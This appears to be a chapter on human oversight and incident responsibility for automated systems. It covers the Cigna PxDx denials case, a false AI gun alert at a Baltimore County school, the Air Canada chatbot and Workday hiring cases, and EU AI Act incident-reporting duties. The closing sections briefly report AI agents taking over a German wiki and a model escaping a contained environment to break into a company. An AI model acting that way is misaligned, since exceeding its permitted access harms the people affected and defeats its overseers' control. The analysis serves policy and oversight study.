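Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. When deciding such a motion, an American court mostly assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law.

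The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors used the system to issue the denials. The judge found this reading of the plans unreasonable because it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also allows only a competent, licensed health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. The judge added that, at an alleged 1.2 seconds per request, the doctors couldn't even oversee the algorithm.

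The judge dismissed the patients' separate claim for the unpaid benefits. So the patients can challenge how Cigna made its decisions even though they haven't shown that it owed them the money. The same distinction is useful for incidents. A manager who approves a restart without looking at the evidence hasn't reviewed it, even if nothing goes wrong.

The court has not yet decided what Cigna's doctors did. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the main allegations but admitted using PxDx on some of two plaintiffs' claims. By August 2026 it had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed that the patients ask by 29 October to represent a wider class and that Cigna respond in January 2027. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut, and the two sets of lawyers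 are sharing depositions.

### Fast reviews that are sound and slow ones that are empty

A quick decision can be a good one. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the bill's diagnosis field is blank, a Cigna doctor needs a second or two to see that the claim can't be approved as submitted. The office that sent the bill can add the missing code and resubmit it. ProPublica itself reported that PxDx let Cigna cheaply identify claims it had a right to deny.

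Average time can also mislead when somebody reviews a batch properly. Suppose a medical director takes 60 of the 121,000 denials at random and spends ten minutes on each patient's file. If 5 per cent of all the denials are wrong, the chance that she finds at least one wrong denial is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

She would then know the list needed work. This is a serious review of the software, and it takes ten hours. That averages 0.3 seconds for each of the 121,000 claims, a quarter of the 1.2 seconds that shocked ProPublica's readers.

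The sample wouldn't help the individual patients, though. At that error rate, about 6,000 of them would have been wrongly denied, and she would have opened about three of their files. Cigna's plans promised each patient a medical director's determination, so reviewing a sample of other people's claims couldn't fulfil that promise. Approving a repaired AI system is different, because the decision concerns the system's overall behaviour, and a random sample of its transcripts is often the best evidence available. A low average time per transcript is therefore no reason to criticise the pharmacy chain's head of digital services, provided that someone read the sample properly.

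Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previously documented vitamin D deficiency, even though he could hardly have documented one without the test. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor may have spent far more than 1.2 seconds on the case, but the stated reason didn't address whether van Terheyden needed the test.

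Medical judgement was needed most earlier, when Cigna chose what to put on the list. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage. Its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 new denials a year and save about $2.4 million, roughly $135 per denial. They also expected "a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test. A doctor who examined the evidence for that change would have affected more patients than one who signed the resulting denials all year. Similarly, the person who sets an Amazon agent's permissions can matter more than the engineer who approves its commands.

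### Records that separate review from formality

An outsider can ask for four kinds of record to find out whether a reviewer examined anything, but each can mislead on its own.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | Whether the reviewer could have read the material | A file can sit open on a screen unread, and sampling lowers the average |
| Material opened | Whether the reviewer saw more than the software's output | Opening a document doesn't prove that anyone read it |
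| Reversals | Whether reviewers ever overrule the software, and whether others later overrule them | Few reversals may mean good software, and few people appeal |
| Reasons | Whether the reviewer dealt with the facts of the case | A template or a language model can supply them |

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong. In May 2023 the chair of a US congressional committee wrote to Cigna that a high rate of successful appeals against PxDx decisions suggested that patients were paying for care the insurer should have covered, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023). That rate may have come from prior authorisations, a different process. Even if it was correct, Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, which would mean 15,000 appeals for every 300,000 denials. If 60 per cent of those appeals succeeded, 9,000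 denials would have been wrong, or 3 per cent of the total, and nobody would have checked the other 285,000. The people who appeal probably have stronger cases than the rest, so neither 60 nor 3 per cent is a good estimate of the error rate. Independent doctors could get a better one by reviewing a random sample of all the denials.

The records are more convincing together. Nine seconds per case might be enough for an expert with a simple question. If reviewers also opened no patient files and almost never paid a claim against the software's advice, the review would be hard to explain as anything but rubber-stamping. For Cigna, the public evidence on review time and file use is disputed, and there is no public figure for how often reviewers paid claims against the software's advice. For Uber, the useful record would be how often one of the two employees refused to close an account that the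 software had flagged, and what that employee had found.

Incident sign-offs are too rare for some of these measures. A manager who approves four restarts a year and refuses none has a reversal rate of zero, which means little. An outsider would have to rely more on which transcripts she opened, what she sent back for more testing before she approved, and whether her reasons mention anything that wasn't in the vendor's summary. The company should log these automatically rather than rely on her memory.

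The organisation under examination usually holds all of this evidence. Three of the six patients who sued Cigna lost the part of their case about PxDx because a Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for their claims. The patients had no evidence to contradict her. Much of what the public knows about how fast Cigna's doctors worked came from internal documents shown to journalists. Uber's drivers were still waiting for an explanation six months after winning the right to one. A deployer's contract with its vendor should therefore cover the vendor's review records as well as its logs.

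## A false gun alert in Baltimore County: vendor, school and police

In October 2025, reviewers examined an image from an AI gun detector at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. They saw within two minutes that there was no gun and cancelled the alert, but armed police still came and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps. These reviewers had checked the image, whereas the complaint in the Uber and Cigna disputes was that reviewers barely looked at the cases they approved.

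Omnilert, a security company in Virginia, supplied the detector, which scans video from a building's existing cameras for objects that look like firearms. The county's school system began deploying it in 2023 and had it in all 165 schools by spring 2024. The school system counts more than 7,000 connected cameras, while state investigators counted 9,500.

### Nineteen minutes

On the evening of 20 October, Taki Allen was waiting with friends for a lift home after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he ate a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a local councilman.

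At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert issued an alert. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the company's monitoring staff review alerts above a set threshold before passing them to a school, and they passed this one on. The alert went to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, according to The Baltimore Banner's report on an investigation by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education.

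Between 7:05 and 7:06, three people reviewed and cancelled the alert: the school system's executive director of school safety, one of its safety managers, and a school safety facilitator from the police department.

Kenwood's principal, Kate Smith, had received the alert by text message. She opened the linked video and paused to enlarge the image. At 7:17, eleven minutes after the cancellation, she reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it was after school hours, that officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

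Allen told WMAR-2 News, in *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, that about eight police cars arrived and officers pointed guns at him. The officers handcuffed and searched him and found the Doritos bag. The principal told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to reach the safety staff, and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds.

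### What each person knew

| Person | What they saw | What they could decide | Did the cancellation reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilert's reviewer | The image that the software flagged | Whether to forward the alert | It came after their part was over |
| School safety staff and the police facilitator | The same images | Whether to cancel the alert or call for a police response | They issued it |
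| Principal | The original alert and video, on a phone | Nothing in the alert system, but she could report a concern | Yes, but she overlooked it |
| School resource officer | The principal's report and, the students allege, a screenshot | Whether to call the precinct | Apparently not |
| Precinct or dispatcher | A report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Whether to send officers, and what to tell them | Apparently not |
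| Officers at the school | The same report and, at some point, the image | How to approach the students | Apparently not before the search |

The entries for the police are the least certain. The official timeline includes a call to the precinct but no dispatcher, and it omits what the resource officer told the precinct. But one police official had helped cancel the alert, so somebody in the department knew there was no threat before it sent anyone.

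The report had also become more alarming by the time it reached the officers. Software had flagged an object, and the people whose job was to check had decided it was harmless. The officers were told of "a suspicious person with a weapon", which sounds as though a witness had seen one. They would presumably have approached the students differently if they had known about the software and the review.

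Baltimore County Police told WMAR-2 News that its officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may be fair to the officers, at least for the decision to drive to the school, but it doesn't explain why the department misinformed them when it had the correct information.

### A cancellation that stopped nobody

The safety staff did well by the conditions for meaningful review. They had the images, apparently knew what to look for, and had a minute or two, which was enough time to judge them. But they had authority only over the alert. Cancelling it meant that the safety office would not call for a police response, but it didn't prevent anyone else from doing so.

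Under the school system's procedure, other staff received alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", but awareness is hard to separate from action in practice. A principal who has just seen a possible gun outside her school and can contact a police officer is likely to do so. If the gun had been real and she had kept quiet because the message was only for awareness, few people would have accepted that excuse.

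OpenAI's Control Room handles a similar problem by applying a stop where the work happens. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents Allen and three friends, proposes something comparable on its campaign page, *Omnilert*. The committee wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone, and officers to know when a call began with an AI alert.

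Six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, probably enough time to call the safety office and check the alert's status. If a teacher sees a gun herself, though, nobody should stop to check first. And if the safety office doesn't answer, the dispatcher should probably send officers and tell them the report is unconfirmed.

The Lawyers' Committee also wants the designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This is riskier, because reviewers who wrongly dismissed a real gun could then block the correction. Telling the dispatcher both opinions would be safer than giving either side a veto.

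### The inspector general's findings

The inspector general's investigation, published in November 2025, found weaknesses in the schools' procedures that let cancelled alerts reach the police as potential active threats, as Matthews reports. It also found that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News. The safety office, which had the final say at 7:06, therefore had very little say after 7:17.

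The investigators also criticised how the alert looked on a phone. A user who zoomed in on the student's hand could overlook the text message saying the alert had been cancelled. Examining the image closely therefore made the principal more likely to miss that others had already reviewed it.

School officials told investigators that administrators, principals and assistant principals had been trained in person before the system went live. The investigators couldn't confirm this because the school system provided no attendance logs. They found that the school system had held only a few meetings about the alerts and had given no individual training. Attendance logs would have shown who attended the training, though not whether they had learned the procedure.

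Principals may also get little practice. The Baltimore Banner reports that the system has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023. If it sent 5,000, each school would have received about 30 on average over two years, or little more than one a month. At that rate, a principal could easily forget the difference between an alert that requires action and one sent for awareness.

Most alerts turned out not to need the police. Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 per cent of the objects that the software initially flagged. Of the alerts that did reach the school system between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1 per cent required police notification. Out of 10,000 initial detections, that means 400 reached the schools and fewer than four called for the police:

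$$10{,}000 \times 0.04 \times 0.01 = 4$$

The students allege that the Kenwood alert gave a 90 per cent probability of a gun. A score for one image can be high even when most alerts are false, and Matthews notes that some of the other alerts involved replica weapons or objects worth inspecting. But a principal who sees "90 per cent" has a strong reason to call the police. If the message had also shown that fewer than one in 100 such alerts needed the police, she might have first checked whether the alert had been cancelled.

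The investigators also considered whether the software was biased, because Allen is Black and complainants said it targeted students of colour. They concluded that it "did not show any bias", since it analyses moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. That doesn't rule out bias, because software that doesn't use race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others, which only a comparison of error rates would reveal. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, asked whether the principal would have contacted the police about white students, a question that no test of the software can answer.

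### "The process functioned as intended"

Omnilert expressed regret but maintained that "the process functioned as intended", WJBC reported. The school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, also said the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to Government Technology. Omnilert accepted that the alert was a false positive. Its spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School AI Security System*. The investigators put more weight on the position and angle of his hand.

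It is reasonable for the detector to flag objects that may not be guns, because a stricter threshold would generally produce fewer false alarms like Kenwood's but miss more real guns. A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert over an alleged miss. The student claims that the software was running but failed to identify the gunman's weapon before he fired. No court has established this. Sending doubtful images to people who can dismiss them in two minutes is a sensible compromise.

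That defence covers events only up to 7:06. The notifications were also part of Omnilert's product, and the investigators found that its users could miss a cancellation while looking at the picture. The school system was responsible for training its principals. It is fair to say that the detection and the review worked "as intended", but the process as a whole hardly did, since police responded to a cancelled alert.

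### Retraining and reminders

The school system accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which were to:

- review how many people receive alerts
- use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format
- train executive staff and police on the alert procedures twice a year.

The school system reported that it had retrained all administrators in November 2025 and that its police partners had also taken part in retraining. Administrators with concerns are now supposed to contact the executive director of school safety or the executive director of schools. The police department reminded resource officers of the procedures for calls after school hours.

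Most of these measures depend on somebody remembering a rule while frightened, and training had mixed results in Skitka's experiments. Sending alerts to fewer people would probably help more, because a principal who receives only confirmed alerts can't pass on a cancelled one. But in a real emergency, she would learn of the gun a minute or two later. None of the announced changes would show a dispatcher that an alert had been cancelled.

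A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert sent police to Parkville High School on a Friday evening. Staff moved students while officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. If the safety office looked at the image and couldn't rule out a gun, calling the police was the right decision, so the false alarm doesn't necessarily mean that the new procedures failed.

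### The students' claims

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his three friends sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials in the county's Circuit Court. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law describes a "chain of human failures" that began with Omnilert's staff (*Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched*, 2026).

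The students accuse Omnilert of negligence, partly because its reviewers failed to recognise that there was no gun. They say school officials lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert, and that the principal sent the resource officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. They accuse the police of stopping and searching them unlawfully. The court has not ruled on any of these claims.

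The inspector general's findings support the complaint's allegations about the cancellation, the principal's failure to notice it and the weak procedures, but they give less support to two others. The complaint accuses officials of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (quoted in Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun*), but there was a protocol, and the safety staff followed it. The complaint also alleges that over 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, whereas the investigators found that over 99 per cent did not require police notification. An alert about a replica rifle, for example, might not require police notification even if the software made no mistake.

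Besides damages, the students want the court to bar the county and its schools from using Omnilert or comparable systems until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. If the court agreed, it would set conditions for resuming use, as Italy's data protection authority did with ChatGPT. The school system could no longer decide for itself that a round of retraining was enough.

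Each defendant can blame someone else. Omnilert can say that the school system cancelled the alert, the school system can say that the principal didn't follow procedure, and the police can say that they responded to the report they received. The principal is the easiest to blame because she was the last person at the school who could have stopped the call, but she didn't choose the message format or the recipients.

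### An airline's chatbot and a vendor's hiring software

Two North American cases from outside policing show how courts and tribunals have divided responsibility between a vendor and a deployer, though neither case binds a Maryland court.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, held the deployer responsible for its chatbot's advice. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website said that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to in its answer, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the case to the tribunal.

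Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, finding that it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal also saw no reason a customer should have to check one page against another. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

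No vendor was a party to that case. If another company had built the chatbot, Air Canada would have had to recover the money from that company separately, under whatever contract they had.

*Mobley v. Workday* concerns whether the vendor can be liable too. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer turned him down. One rejection came in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in federal court in California, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

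Workday replied that employers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the main part of the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. US discrimination laws count an employer's agents as employers, and Mobley alleged that the employers had handed Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and recommending others. A company that only supplied a spreadsheet for sorting candidates would not be an agent. Lin was also concerned that employers could otherwise escape the law by passing discriminatory decisions to a vendor.

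In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action. Applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's tools had allegedly screened out since September 2020 could be invited to join. The ruling did not decide whether the tools discriminated, and Workday can ask the court to split up the group once both sides have exchanged evidence.

Lin's reasoning is relevant to the Kenwood case because Omnilert's employees look at images and choose which ones a school will see, so it would be hard to call the company a mere toolmaker. But the students are suing Omnilert for negligence, which requires them to show that it owed them a duty of care, fell short of it and caused them harm, not that it was the school system's agent. Omnilert will probably argue that the cancellation broke the causal chain between its alert and the police response.

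### What the contract settles

Vendors and deployers usually settle much of this in advance, in the contract. Five kinds of term matter most after an incident.

A duty to notify sets what a vendor must report, to whom and how quickly. It should give a specific deadline, because the vendor and the customer will interpret "promptly" differently. The duty should also cover faults that the vendor discovers through another customer. Omnilert says more than 600 schools in 50 districts use its technology. If a cancellation is easy to miss on a phone in Baltimore County, it may be just as easy to miss in the other districts, and they should hear about the problem from Omnilert rather than from the news.

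What each party can prove often depends on its access to logs. For Kenwood, the useful records would include the software's score, the Omnilert reviewer's decision, and when each of the 15 recipients received and opened the alert and the cancellation. A deployer needs a right to obtain these records in a readable form and a promise that the vendor will keep them long enough. The school system's three-year contract ends in 2027, and the students filed their suit in November 2026. If access ended with the contract, the school system might need a court order to get evidence for its own defence.

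The power to suspend is the deployer's right to switch the system off without breaching the contract. A school that must keep paying for a detector it has turned off has a reason to turn it back on early. The vendor may also want a right to suspend the service, for example when it finds a dangerous fault. In that case, the contract should require the vendor to warn the deployer, so that the deployer can have people take over the software's work. The contract should also give one side the final decision on restarting.

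An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses when an outsider sues, and what it covers depends on its wording. If Omnilert had promised to cover claims "arising from the use of the service", the school system could probably pass on much of the cost of the students' suit. If it had promised to cover only claims caused by its own negligence, the two would first have to argue about whether forwarding the image was negligent. A deployer can also indemnify the vendor, and one that agrees to cover claims caused by untrained staff could end up paying for the vendor's lawyers as well as its own.

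Finally, a liability cap limits what one side can recover from the other, often to the fees paid over the previous year. The Baltimore Banner reports that the school system's contract is worth $2.6 million over three years, or about $867,000 a year. Suppose a contract of this size had a cap of one year's fees, and a court ordered the school system to pay $3 million for harm that was entirely the vendor's fault. The school system could recover $867,000 from the vendor and would have to pay the remaining $2.13 million itself. If the cap also applies to the indemnity, this limit holds even when the vendor has promised to cover every claim.

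The cap would not bind the students, who never signed the contract and can sue the vendor directly. Two companies also cannot use a contract to escape duties that a statute imposes on each of them, and the EU's AI Act imposes different duties on providers and deployers.

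## The EU AI Act: how duties after an incident are divided

Under the EU's AI Act, the company that develops an AI system and the organisation that uses it have separate duties when the system fails. A contract between them can't cancel those duties. The strictest rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, credit scoring, marking exams and emergency medical triage, as well as AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Most of these rules don't apply yet.

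### What applies now and what waits

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the high-risk rules. In it, lawmakers concluded that delays to technical standards and national supervisory arrangements had made compliance harder than expected. The law firm Osborne Clarke gives the current dates in its marked-up copy of the amended Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

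| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first prohibited practices, staff AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for providers of those models, and most remaining rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Oversight, correction and deployer duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and emergency triage |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

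Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. It formally applied from 2 August 2026, but the rules for classifying a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028. The most natural reading is that nobody has to file a report under Article 73 until those rules apply.

### What an overseer must be able to do

Article 14 deals with design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

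- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. It must describe these measures in the instructions for use. For example, the maker of triage software could design the software to show the main reasons for each ranking, and could instruct hospitals to have a nurse check every patient it moves down the queue.

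Article 26 requires a deployer to follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer can otherwise organise its own resources as it likes. Oversight depends on both the system's design and the deployer's staffing. Even a well-trained nurse can't stop software that has no stop function, and a stop button is of little use if she needs a manager's permission to press it.

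These duties cover most of the conditions for meaningful review, but not all of them.

| Condition | Provider's part | Deployer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Understandable output, instructions and automatic logs | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Time | No explicit duty | Only if "necessary support" includes time |
| Competence | Explain the system's abilities and limits | Choose and train suitable people |
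| Authority | Build in ways to override and stop the system | Allow overseers to use them |
| Record of reasons | Log the system's operation | No general duty to record why an overseer agreed |

Article 14 mentions automation bias by name, but its only requirement on this point is that the provider enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency. Skitka's students already knew that their aid was fallible, so awareness alone probably won't achieve much.

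The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, which recognises people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces or other features with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The logs must identify those people. Separate verification matters because adding a second person at the same screen didn't reduce errors in Skitka's experiment.

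EU or national lawmakers can waive the double check for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate. These authorities can detain people or turn them away, so the check may be missing where a false match would do the most harm.

### A death in an emergency department

In an invented case set in March 2028, a public hospital uses software that ranks patients in its emergency department by urgency. The company that sells the software under its own name is the provider. It bought the underlying language model from another supplier. One Monday night the software puts a man with sepsis near the bottom of the queue, the nurse on duty accepts the ranking, and the man dies after waiting five hours. The Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. In this example, the software doesn't also count as a medical device.

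The Act still covers the death even though the nurse made the decision, because a serious incident includes harm that a system indirectly leads to. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance that still doesn't seem to be final, although the Act set a deadline of August 2025. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft uses an incorrect medical analysis as an example of indirect causation.

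The hospital must suspend the software if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such products, without undue delay. Because the duty to suspend refers to use as instructed, the hospital could argue that Article 26 didn't oblige it to suspend the software if the nurse had ignored the instructions, though it would be reckless to keep using it.

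After a death, the hospital must also immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules in Article 73 apply to the hospital itself. This puts it in a better position than the warehouse in the Japanese scenario, whose response could depend on whether a supplier answered the phone at night.

Otherwise, the provider files the formal report with the authority in the country where the incident happened. It must do so immediately after establishing a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the harm. In the case of a death, suspicion is enough. The final deadline depends on the harm:

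| Type of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

A power cut has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, presumably because lawmakers thought an infrastructure failure was more likely to still be spreading while the provider investigated.

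The reporting period starts when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. If the hospital knows on Tuesday but doesn't reach the provider until Friday, the provider may already have lost three of its ten days. The provider can file an incomplete report first and the rest later.

The provider then investigates without delay, assesses the risk and takes corrective action. When the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes with the deployer that reported it. The hospital therefore has a role in the investigation, and it has evidence that the provider may lack, such as how long the man waited and what the nurse saw on her screen.

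The provider must tell the authorities before it carries out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If an engineer retrained the model on Wednesday, investigators might be unable to establish on Friday why Monday's version had ranked the patient so low.

The limit is weaker than it appears, because the provider has to inform the authorities but doesn't have to wait for their permission. It also covers only investigations, not repairs, so a provider might claim that an update was a correction under Article 20, which requires immediate action when a system breaches the Act. The safest course is to disable the software, save an exact copy of the faulty version with its logs, and tell the authority before changing anything. The hospital needs to be careful too, because the limit doesn't bind deployers. A hospital technician who adjusted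 the ranking threshold could destroy evidence without breaching it.

Companies and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. This rule might not have applied to the pharmacy chain that deleted its chats after 24 hours, because a general chat assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission of the incident immediately. If the system breaches the Act, the provider must make it comply, disable it, withdraw it from the market or recall it, and must inform deployers where applicable. Other hospitals using the same software should therefore hear about the fault from the provider.

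### When the hospital or its supplier changes places

The hospital can become the provider if it repairs the software itself. Under Article 25, this happens when a deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system or makes a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If the hospital's data team retrains the triage model on local patients to recognise sepsis better, this may make the software safer, but the hospital could take on all the provider's duties, including testing, documentation and reporting.

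The original company would no longer be the provider of that version. It would still have to cooperate, share technical documents, disclose known weaknesses and give access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. Before its staff begin a repair, a hospital should find out whether the repair would shift these duties.

The supplier of the language model has a more limited role. It must agree in writing with the triage company on the information, technical access and other help the company needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises advanced AI, may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. If one company had developed both the model and the triage software, it would send its incident report to the AI Office instead of the national authority.

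If the software were a medical device, the provider would report the death under the rules for medical devices, and Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights obligations, which avoids two reports about one death. By August 2027 the Commission must also specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and its decision may limit the Act's design and provider duties for such devices. Hospital managers will need to know which regime covers each product, because two programs on the same ward could have different reporting routes.

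### Nobody has to sign for the restart

The Act sets out who must suspend a system, report an incident, investigate it and correct the system, but none of the articles on these duties requires a named person to approve switching the system back on. Article 26 specifies when the hospital must suspend the software, but not when it may resume using it. If the provider announced a fix, the hospital could switch the software back on the same day without anyone recording who made the decision or what they had read.

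Four other provisions come close. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and staff, including for modifications and incident reports. The framework could name someone to approve a repair, but it covers the provider's staff, not the hospital's, and it doesn't have to mention restarts.

The Act requires a provider to sign a declaration of conformity, which states that its system meets the requirements and gives the signatory's name and function. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, so someone may have to sign again after a major repair. A minor repair wouldn't require this. The signature covers the product in general, not whether one emergency department is ready to use it again.

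Article 27 applies to the hospital because it is a public body. Before first using a high-risk system, the hospital must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and describe how it will carry out human oversight and what internal governance arrangements will apply if something goes wrong. The assessment would be a natural place to state that the medical director approves a restart after a doctor has compared a sample of new rankings with the patients' records, but the hospital could also leave the restart out.

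A regulator that has ordered the provider to withdraw the software can keep it off the market. Italy's data protection authority used its own powers in a similar way with ChatGPT. If the hospital suspended the software itself and no authority intervened, the hospital decides when to resume using it.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

Separate rules already apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products. Under Article 55, providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission can fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*).

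The voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed makes the duty more specific by setting deadlines. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that a company has five days to report a cybersecurity breach, and fifteen if an incident seriously harms the environment, property, or people's health or rights. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, providers must also keep incident documentation for at least five years, compared with a minimum of six months for a high-risk system's logs.

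The code also covers near misses, which Hennis says the Act never mentions. If serious incidents or near misses suggest that a model's risks are no longer acceptable, the company must reassess its whole safety framework. It doesn't have to report each near miss, so the AI Office may see the new framework without knowing about every near miss that led to it.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code requires companies to assign four responsibilities internally: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. Companies must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. This is a stronger commitment to resources than Article 26 makes for a hospital nurse. But these are standing responsibilities, and a company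 could assign all four without deciding who may restart a model after an incident.

The threshold for a serious incident is uncertain. In September 2026 the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about its agents taking over a dormant German wiki. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells AI training, finds it hard to fit the event into the legal definition, since nobody died, infrastructure kept working and no serious damage was apparent. He thinks the code may have encouraged OpenAI to file, because its signatories agree that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

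Yet OpenAI filed no formal report about another event, the "RubyGems" security incident, a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv also found the Act unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. It would help if the AI Office published anonymised examples of incidents that do and don't meet that threshold, since companies currently have to guess and outsiders can't tell whether a guess is reasonable or self-serving.

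### A model that never left the laboratory

The Act may not apply to the Hugging Face break-in at all, because the model that did most of the damage was never on sale. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules, because Article 55, too, applies to providers of models already on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* identifies the same gap.

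The exemption may not apply here, because it doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions and agents that break into a real company are plainly acting outside the laboratory. OpenAI had not set out to run a real-world test, though, which could support the opposite reading. According to MLex (2026), it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained environment, and lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the law needs updating.

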